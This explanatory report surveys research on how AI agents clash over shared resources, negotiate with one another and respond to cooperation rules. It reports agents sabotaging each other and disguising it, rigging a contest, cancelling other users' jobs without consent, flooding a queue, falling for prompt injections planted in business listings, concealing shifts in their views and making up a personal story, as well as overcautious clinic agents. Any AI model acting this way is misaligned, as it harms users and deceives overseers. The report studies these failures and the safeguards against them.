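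*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested groups of five copies of a model on this problem, requiring them to act simultaneously without communicating. Gemini 2.5 Flash groups deadlocked in 90% of runs. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of the five models, at 25%. Agents that picked their moves at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs, though with 20 to 30 runs per model, the difference between GPT-5.2 and random choice is not statistically significant. Random choice works well here because it rarely leads all five agents to make the same move. Doubling the group to ten cut Gemini's rate to 10%, probably because a larger group is more likely to include an agent that acts differently, and one such agent is enough to prevent deadlock.

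Most models had no deadlocks when they took turns, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs because its agents often waited until time ran out.

### The job queue as a commons

A commons is a resource, such as a shared pasture, that many parties can use and each can help exhaust. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues apply this idea to shared codebases, databases and computing power in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*. Anthropic's job-queue experiment is an extreme case. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

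A simple model shows how this can happen without malice. Suppose ten agents share a server that has capacity for 1,000 jobs an hour, and each agent has more jobs than it can place. Answering a request takes one hundredth of the capacity needed for a job, and the server accepts jobs from each agent in proportion to the number of requests that agent sends. If every agent sends 100 requests an hour, answering them uses the capacity of 10 jobs, which leaves room for 990 jobs, or 99 per agent.

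If one agent sends 1,000 requests instead, it gets 516 jobs and each of the others drops to 52. That agent gets all the benefit of its extra requests, but all the agents share the loss of server capacity. The others do better by sending more requests too, and the increases stop only when each agent sends 9,000. The server then spends 90% of its capacity on answering requests and accepts 100 jobs, ten per agent. An agent that cuts back alone gets even fewer, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

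If the server's capacity is *C* jobs, each request uses up the equivalent of *c* jobs, and an agent sends *x* of a total of *X* requests, the agent gets *Cx*/*X* − *cx* jobs. With *n* identical agents, no agent gains by changing its own *x* when *X* = *C*(*n* − 1)/(*cn*). The server then accepts only *C*/*n* jobs, so the waste grows with the number of agents. Anthropic does not report its system's capacity, so the number of jobs lost to the flood is unknown.

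Agents can deplete a shared resource even when they have a common goal and can communicate. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol had to "build a thriving civilization" in Minecraft. Within 90 seconds they had harvested almost all the trees near their starting point. The agents later introduced permits, a ration ledger and a plan that told them to replant and to look for wood farther away. Their leader was simply the agent listed first in the directory. The rules came too late to prevent a wood shortage, and the group spent much of the three-hour run in crowded shelters, short of food. This was a single run, so other groups may behave differently.

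Shared resources can also suffer because too few agents act. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 simulated researchers an agent and a list of jobs. The agents shared one overnight computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. Each group's score was the value of the jobs it finished, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
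|---|---|---|
| One agent serving all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Larger groups also scored lower, and the factor most strongly associated with this was spending on jobs that never finished. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it didn't.

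### Conventions that nobody sets

Agents can also become alike by watching one another. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) studied choices with no right answer. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. The researchers then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' current opinions and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

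Most models tended to adopt the more popular opinion. If *m* is the majority's lead as a share of the group, an agent joins the majority with a probability of about ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. In a group of 50 where 30 agents hold opinion A and 20 hold B, *m* is 0.2. With *β* = 0.5, an agent picks A with a probability of 55%, less than A's current share of 60%, so the lead tends to shrink. With *β* = 3, the probability is 77%, so the lead tends to grow. A small lead tends to grow once *β* exceeds 1. Reaching unanimity requires a higher *β*, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

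For most models, *β* fell as the group grew, so each had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The GPT-4 Turbo simulation at that size ran only once, and all these models are now old.

Researchers disagree about what causes the limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception, since models recognise a clear majority in a group of any size but lose track of a narrow one in a large group. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, and link the limit to the social setting of the prompt. If perception is the cause, showing each agent a vote count instead of a long list might let larger groups agree.

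Convergence helps when the options are equally good and everyone gains by matching, as with a date format or a naming scheme. A large group can then agree without a manager. Convergence does harm when agents need to differ, as they did when choosing branch names, or when the majority is wrong. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo told Öz (2026) that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination but do not establish that agents can cooperate on complex tasks. The experiment had no rewards, division of work or unequal information.

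Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in tests with pairs of words that a group of agents can even settle on an option its members individually disfavour. According to City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, larger groups became more predictable for every model and word pair. The group size at which the outcome became effectively certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. With the words "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". A company that tests five agents and deploys fifty could miss such a shift.

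### Three agents, three languages

Communication and restraint can't fully resolve a clash if the agents' instructions are incompatible. Anthropic tested this case, inspired by something it had seen in real use. In each run, three copies of one model worked on separate virtual machines, and a fourth machine held a program written in Python. Anthropic told one agent to migrate the program to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

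The agents soon noticed that their changes kept disappearing and assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. With every model tested, they resorted to sabotage, shutting down one another's programs, blocking one another's accounts and disguising what they had done. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed on a resolution; and runs where the conflict was never settled.

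*When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post from Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 61% and 60% of runs ended by force, and the rest ended in passivity or a truce, or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it counts runs in which one agent first locked out the others and later restored their access. The truces also didn't always serve the users. In many, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest. The Rust agent proposed criteria that looked neutral but that it expected to favor Rust, and the other two accepted the result and dropped their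 assignments. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users lost what they had asked for through an agreement they took no part in.

Anthropic chose the contradictory orders and gave the agents full administrator rights, so the results indicate how such a conflict may develop, but not how often one will arise in ordinary use.

### Steps that prevent clashes

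Researchers have tested some remedies in controlled comparisons, all run in simulations. Others have so far only been proposed, or are in use but have not been measured.

| Step | Clash it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas on requests | Flooded queues | Proposed |
| Stated priorities or a team lead | Wasted shared budgets | Tested, helped |
| Locks and ownership | Two agents changing the same thing | In use, effect not measured |
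| A fixed order for taking items | Deadlock | Tested, helped |
| Messages, forums and shared records | Agents unaware of others' plans | Tested, mixed results |
| Different models | Identical mistakes | Proposed |
| An instruction to stop and ask a human | Contradictory orders | Proposed |

**Quotas** remove the reward for asking more often. In the ten-agent example, a cap of 100 requests each would raise the total from 100 jobs back to 990. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends setting such caps, along with minimum waiting times between requests, in software the agents cannot change. Asking the agents to hold back would be less effective, because an agent that complies alone loses its place to the others. Contracts and reputation can also change what an agent gains by holding back, but a company that runs every agent can enforce a limit directly.

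**Stated priorities** let agents know which jobs matter most, which a quota does not. They worked well in a second test by Paliskara and colleagues, in which four users' agents tried to merge code before a deadline, without enough time to merge everything. The agents delivered 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% when one agent served all users. The researchers then gave the agents a priority order and added a lead, which announced at the start that the last item would not be merged in time. This raised the result to 97% for both models, though with only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order. In the computing-budget test, adding a lead helped at every group size, even when the lead could only give advice.

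**Locks and ownership** prevent two agents from changing the same thing at once. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) describes a software company whose coding agents asked one another for permission instead. Merged changes fell from 33 a day to about 12, and the median time from first draft to merge rose from 1.1 to 13.6 hours. An internal review attributed this partly to agents waiting for another agent's approval, though a disk failure the same week may have contributed. The agents have used a lock to claim shared machine capacity since 11 November 2026, but SoluTerminal considers it too early to measure the effect.

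Ownership also means restricting who can cancel a job or revoke an account. Without administrator rights, the three migrating agents could not have locked one another out. In the budget test, this restriction would have prevented takeovers, but it might have lowered the group's output unless a lead could reassign the budget.

Locks can cause deadlock when agents need two items each, and having agents take the items in **a fixed order** prevents this. Hasan and BusiReddyGari told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take the left fork first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked in 90% of runs, then had no deadlocks in 20 runs. Telling agents to wait a turn or two at random before acting worked equally well. Both rules make identical agents behave differently. Including an agent's number in every branch name it creates would prevent duplicate names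 in the same way.

**Messages** help only under certain conditions. In the fork experiment, one round of messages before each move left the deadlock rate at 87%, while three rounds eliminated deadlocks. The agents presumably needed the extra rounds to respond to one another's plans. Even then, they did what they had announced only 76% of the time. *CooperBench*, a test with pairs of coding agents, also found that agents break their commitments.

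Agents sometimes coordinate better through a shared record than through direct messages. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a fully booked clinic where each patient had an agent and all agents could read common patient notes. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and in about 70% with them. In the computing-budget test, by contrast, removing messages cut Opus 5's score from 30% to 7%. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on rules, and adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on the model's willingness to collaborate. Agents would also have to read the forum. In a test with group food orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages, which rescued more failed orders than running the task again.

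Using different models should make identical mistakes less likely, and Anderson recommends monitoring an agent with a model from a different family. No experiment described here has measured how much this helps. Using different models may do little to reduce conformity, since De Marzo and colleagues found the same tendency to follow the majority in models from three families. Varying the agents' contexts is easier, and the fork experiment suggests that even a small difference in instructions can be enough.

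**Telling agents to stop and ask a human** is the most direct remedy for contradictory orders, because only the users or their employer can decide which language the program should use. Some agents in the migration experiment asked for a human without being told to, but often after the sabotage had begun. *The Agents Called a Truce* therefore proposes that the surrounding system automatically halt the agents when they repeatedly overwrite one another's work.

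Agents can also fail by being too cautious. In the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often offered urgent patients a waiting list or self-care advice when they should have moved a routine appointment. Their success rate rose from 65% to 92% under stricter instructions to book a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and finish before ending the call. A stop rule should therefore specify its triggers, such as a change that another agent has undone twice, and leave agents free to act otherwise.

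## Sending an agent to negotiate with another agent

A company can enforce quotas and locks on its own agents, but not on an agent that works for someone else. Agents with different principals have to agree on terms, and their principals have opposing interests on price. Before sending an agent to bargain, a principal has to decide which model to use, what limits to set, what to keep private and which deals need a person's approval.

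### How a price divides the gain

A reservation price is the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. It depends on their alternatives as well as on how much they value the item. If a phone is worth $900 to a buyer who can get the same phone elsewhere for $650, the buyer's reservation price is $650. When the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal. The difference is the surplus, and the price they agree on determines how much of it each side gets.

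In an Anthropic experiment, one agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while a stronger agent sold the same bicycle for $65. If, for illustration, the seller would accept no less than $30 and the buyer would pay no more than $70, the surplus is $40.

| Outcome | Seller keeps | Buyer keeps | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $38 | $8 | $32 | 20% |
| Sale at $65 | $35 | $5 | 87.5% |
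| No deal | $0 | $0 | – |

If the seller's limit is *s*, the buyer's limit is *b* and the price is *p*, the seller's share is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*) and the buyer's share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*). Raising the price from $38 to $65 moves $27 from the buyer to the seller, but their combined gain stays at $40 unless the deal fails.

Deals fail because each side has a reason to hide its limit. Suppose a seller whose limit is $30 knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $30 and $90, and makes a single final offer. A price of *p* gives the seller an average gain of (*p* − 30)(90 − *p*)/60, which is highest at $60. At that price the seller gains $15 on average, but half of the possible worthwhile deals fail. A seller who starts high and comes down can recover some of the lost sales by charging different buyers different prices, which economists call price discrimination.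 This works less well if buyers expect the price to fall and wait.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a market in which AI agents traded second-hand goods for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers became the agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

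Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, instead. Only one version counted, an all-Opus one, and participants did not know which until the end. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The participants then met and exchanged the goods.

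The random assignment made it possible to estimate the effect of having the stronger model.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the effect on an item's chance of selling falls just short. The stronger model was worth about 13% of the $20.05 average price to a seller and 12% to a buyer. These price estimates compare the same item across markets, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. The experiment randomized who had which model, but not which agents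 traded with each other. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, some of the price difference reflects better searching rather than better haggling.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions were no more likely to sell. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models, because participants chose their own instructions and Claude judged from the interviews which instructions were aggressive.

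A competition run by MIT researchers suggests that instructions can matter. Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that took part in over 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan reports that warmth helped and that aggressive agents reached more impasses. Project Deal's participants mostly expressed a preference about tone (one asked for, and got, an agent in the style of an exasperated cowboy), whereas the competition's entrants were trying to write the best prompt they could.

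The agents also knew little about their principals. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees at six offices traded books through agents, each agent chatted with its principal for five minutes and then ranked ten books. Its ranking agreed with the principal's own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The market fell short of the best outcome mostly because agents knew too little about people's tastes, and less because they traded badly. When Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times, the choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

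### Whether people notice a weaker agent

Anthropic concluded from Project Deal that people represented by the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

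Participants also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If each person had tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time, so the rankings don't show that people could tell the difference.

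It isn't good evidence that they couldn't, either. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the same agent's results for the finding to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of all users preferred the stronger agent's results, a sample of 28 would reach that number only about half the time. The observed 61% is compatible with either no preference or a clear one.

There are still reasons to expect losses to go unnoticed. The bicycle's seller would accept $30 and the buyer would pay $70, so both can be content with a price of either $38 or $65. Project Deal's participants saw all four results, which a customer in an ordinary market never would. Customers who cannot see what a better agent would have achieved also have little reason to pay for one. But the stakes were small, and people might be more attentive when selling a house. The average participant in the real market bought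 between two and three items and sold as many, so the price effects would add up to roughly $14 per person.

### How the stronger negotiators bargain

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents divide a surplus when the researchers know both the buyer's and the seller's price limits. Five models played buyer and seller in all 25 pairings. Each pairing bargained over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A worthwhile deal existed for 400 of the products, and for the other 200 the buyer's limit was below the seller's. The agents had up to ten rounds and could look up past prices.

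The table's first two columns of figures show the average share of the surplus in completed deals. The last two show that share multiplied by the proportion of possible deals that the model completed.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Buyer, counting failed deals | Seller, counting failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
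| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers did better than buyers in nearly every pairing, probably because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 used this advantage most, opening at an average of 3.04 times its own limit, which would be about $91 for the bicycle with its $30 limit. As a seller, o3 then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin each round, so its next price would be about $58. A buyer with a $70 limit could accept that, leaving the seller with 69% of the $40 surplus. The other four models opened at about twice their limit, or $60 for the bicycle, so the seller could get at most 75% of the surplus, and only if the buyer accepted immediately.

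Despite these demands, o3 also had the highest completion rate in both roles. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the largest concessions and gave up earliest, and it ended with the smallest share and the fewest deals, at 86.4% of those possible.

When no worthwhile deal existed, the agents should have walked away. Most did, but GPT-4.1 sellers agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations when the buyer was o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers did so in 9.5%. The o3 buyers almost never broke their own limits. A test against an easy opponent can therefore miss cases where an agent gives in under pressure.

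Another comparison, *LLM Rationalis?*, found that better models did not negotiate better. Four models settled on fixed points near one end of the possible range, whatever their bargaining position. The two studies used different tasks, and Bergemann and colleagues gave every agent expert advice on tactics, which stronger models may have used better. *PieArena* (2026), which uses cases from business-school courses, found that several agents matched or exceeded top business-school students. All five models in the Yale tournament date from 2025, so its ranking is of little use for choosing a model now, though the tactics that separated them may stay relevant for longer.

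### Bargaining over more than price

When a deal has several terms, negotiators can increase the surplus as well as divide it. Suppose an extended warranty costs a car dealer $200 and is worth $900 to the buyer. Adding the warranty and raising the price by $500 leaves the dealer $300 better off and the buyer $400 better off. To make such trades, an agent has to learn what the other side values and ask for something in return.

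Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, tested both steps in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. They had agents running on an open Qwen3 model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. They told neither side, one side or both sides what the other cared about most, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition. They scored each agent's result from 0, where it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

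Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 100 negotiations per condition, chance could explain the seller's loss and the extra failures. It is therefore safer to conclude that the information did not help the seller than that it hurt the seller.

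The agents understood the information. Midway through a negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with more than 70% accuracy, and the sellers' reasoning showed they also knew a good deal about what buyers wanted. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who conceded their preferred model or interior got less than $1,000 extra on average. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

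Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in return. Between informed agents, failed deals rose from 13% to 20%, and the agreements were no more efficient. Each proposal made sense on its own, but the two sides' proposals did not build on each other.

### Choosing among many sellers

A shopping agent also has to decide whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase had value only if it included everything the customer had asked for, such as a particular dish and live music. That value was twice the average price of the items, and the customer's gain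 was the value minus the price paid.

When the customers' agents received only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, the agents did worse but still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, because they could ask about amenities that the rule ignored.

Giving the agents more search results made their choices worse. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

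The agents also usually accepted the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, and even there it chose the third offer only 13% of the time. Accepting the first offer does no harm when the offers are equally good, but it costs the customer money when a better one is about to arrive. It also rewards businesses for answering quickly instead of improving their prices or service. A principal can counter this by requiring the agent to collect a set number of offers, or wait a set time, before paying.

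### Manipulation by the other side

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in the descriptions that customers' agents read. The tactics were false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and two kinds of prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent. In one injection, a restaurant announced an emergency and told agents not to contact the other restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any tactic. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the cheating business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the stronger injection in the restaurant market.

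One agent can persuade another without hidden instructions. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), another Salesforce publication, describes 450 scenarios in which a seller's agent tried to talk a buyer's agent out of its preferred choice, such as a BMW, and into another, such as a Tesla. Across six models, adding images made sales persuasion about 17% more effective than text alone. In separate tests with misinformation, a written description of a misleading image made agents more cautious, but the image itself made them easier to sway. An agent that passes a safety test with text may therefore fail when the same claim is presented as an image.

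Venkit and colleagues also ran 4,400 simulations of social networks with 18 to 42 members, in which one or two agents tried to change the others' minds. Persuaded agents began repeating the argument to others unprompted. Fewer than 0.2% of messages admitted a change of mind, even though separate probes showed that the agents' choices had shifted. A company that checks only its agents' conversations could miss the shift. Salesforce sells both agents and controls for them, so it has a commercial interest in these warnings. Its summary does not give the underlying results for each model.

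People can manipulate a seller's agent too. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an agent that ran a shop in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Agents can also mislead without trying to gain anything. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The story was harmless in a conversation about borrowing a dog for a day, but if an agent made up the service history of a used car, the seller could be held responsible for the false claim.

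### Inequality between stronger and weaker agents

If better agents get better prices, people who can afford them may gain at the expense of people who cannot. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), warns that markets of agents could worsen inequality. In a study described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, sellers with weaker agents made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents. The range was wider for buyers in the Yale tournament, from 61.8% of the surplus for an o3 buyer facing DeepSeek-V3 to 11.6% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash buyer facing o3.

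In Project Deal, a seller who switches from Haiku to Opus gains $2.68 per sale, and a buyer who switches saves $2.45. These effects suggest that if both switch, the price rises by only $0.23. Each side has a reason to pay for the better model whatever the other does, but neither gets a much better price once both have paid. If the upgrade brought nothing else, this would be a social dilemma like the prisoner's dilemma. But Opus users also completed about two more deals each, so better agents may create some surplus as well as compete for it.

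A better negotiating model doesn't always cost more per token. In the Yale tournament, o3 and GPT-4.1 had the same list price, but as sellers, o3 kept 77% of the surplus and GPT-4.1 kept 58%. Using o3 would still cost more in total, because users also pay for the text it generates while reasoning. Some of the gap between users may therefore come from knowing which model to choose. Market rules can reduce the advantage of skilled haggling. Tomašev and colleagues consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly, and a shop with fixed prices charges every customer's agent the same.

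### What the principal has to decide

A general ranking of models is a poor guide to which one to send, because performance depends on the role. In the Yale tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer but nearly level with GPT-4.1 as a seller. A principal should test candidates in the role they will play, against strong opponents, and include cases where they should walk away. Very small models may not finish a negotiation. In a benchmark of more than 110 negotiation tasks summarised in *LLMs better sellers than buyers*, Claude Opus 4.5 closed every deal, while Llama-3.1-8B ran out of time in nearly half of its negotiations.

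Training an agent specifically to negotiate risks improving one outcome while worsening another. Bergemann and colleagues first trained small open models to imitate another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled the small models' share of the surplus but led them to complete fewer deals. Further training by trial and error raised the number of completed deals again but eroded the gain in surplus share. The reward did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal, so the models learned to close deals rather than walk away.

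A target is the price a buyer hopes for and a limit is the most they will pay, but an agent may not treat either as binding. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. Writing "never pay more than $500" in the prompt is better than stating a hope, but a check in ordinary software is safer because nothing the other agent says can change it. The Yale simulator keeps binding offers separate from conversation, so a program could inspect every offer before it goes out. Payment protocols can enforce a spending cap in a similar way. If warranty, delivery date or quantity also matter, they need their own limits, or the agent may stay within the price limit by conceding on them.

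The principal should also choose the opening price, since it strongly influences the final one. In the $65 bicycle sale, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference. If the buyer's agent had started at $40, the same split would have given $57.50. An extreme opening can end the conversation, but the Yale results suggest that it doesn't have to if the agent then makes real concessions.

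**What to keep private.** A reservation price is the most damaging thing to reveal, because the other side can then hold out for a price just inside it. In the same bicycle sale, the buyer's agent said in its first message that it could spend up to $100. Revealing a deadline or a lack of alternatives can be just as damaging. One untested precaution is to leave the limit out of the agent's instructions and have a separate program approve or reject each offer. The agent then cannot disclose the limit, although it may bargain less well without knowing it, and an opponent could still probe for it with repeated offers.

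Keeping everything secret also has a downside. A restaurant cannot confirm that it has outdoor seating if the customer's agent will not ask. In the car negotiations, the combined score of buyer and seller rose from 1.10 to 1.15 when both knew each other's priorities. A reasonable compromise is to reveal which terms matter but hide how much the principal would pay for them. This worked well for buyers against Salesforce's accommodating sellers, but a more skilled seller might raise the price of whatever the buyer wants most.

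Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents assist people instead of replacing them, particularly in high-stakes transactions, and Anthropic says it does not think agents should be deployed the way they were in Project Deal, without human involvement. Requiring approval for every purchase would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, so a principal needs specific triggers for approval. Useful triggers include a price above a set amount, a counterparty new to the principal, a term the instructions do not cover, and a product other than the one requested.

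A quick approval would have caught the duplicate snowboard and the $900 phone. It might not catch a merely poor price, given how fair participants found the deals weaker agents made for them. The person approving a deal needs something to compare it with, such as recent prices for the same item and the other offers the agent received, including those it turned down. The agent's summary is not enough, because if the seller has persuaded the agent, its summary may repeat the seller's arguments.

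## Choosing rules that make cooperation pay

A principal controls only the agent it sends to bargain, and the designer of a marketplace or a shared data service may control none of the agents that use it. When agents benefit from behaving selfishly, the designer can try to change the agents or the game they play.

### Changing the agents or changing the game

Researchers have tried to make agents more cooperative by giving them a prosocial persona, prompting them to think about the long term, or fine-tuning them (training them further) on moral decisions. An organisation that owns every agent in a system can use any of these methods. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that on a shared platform, these methods depend on users and model providers choosing to apply them.

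Those who do apply them may end up worse off. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two agents that share a data service, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. An agent trained to cooperate unconditionally earns 0 against a defector and lets the defector earn 5, so its owner has a reason to undo the training.

The alternative is a cooperation mechanism, a rule of interaction that makes cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent. For example, roommates might agree that whoever leaves a mess pays for the next cleaning, which gives even an untidy roommate a reason to clean up.

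### How models behave without such rules

Early evidence suggested that better reasoning makes models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma 100 times each. GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 16 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times and its reasoning version only 3 times, while reasoning barely changed how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated.

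Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of a game in which members could contribute to a joint project. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. But groups with more o1 members earned less in total, which ultimately lowered individual earnings too.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents each received 20 tokens and could put some into a pool, which grew by 60% before its members shared it equally. Agents could choose either a pool without sanctions or one whose members had a separate budget for rewarding or punishing one another. Llama 3.3 70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always chose the pool with sanctions. o1-mini agents contributed 5.4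 and chose that pool only 28% of the time, so optional enforcement did little for the agents that contributed least.

More reasoning did not always reduce cooperation in this experiment. The model o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest. But at the highest setting, agents ended each round with 37 tokens on average, fewer than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably caused this loss, because it took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

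These models are now old, and later results are more mixed. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect almost every time in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. But they told each model to maximise its own points, which makes defection the correct choice in a one-shot game, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal.

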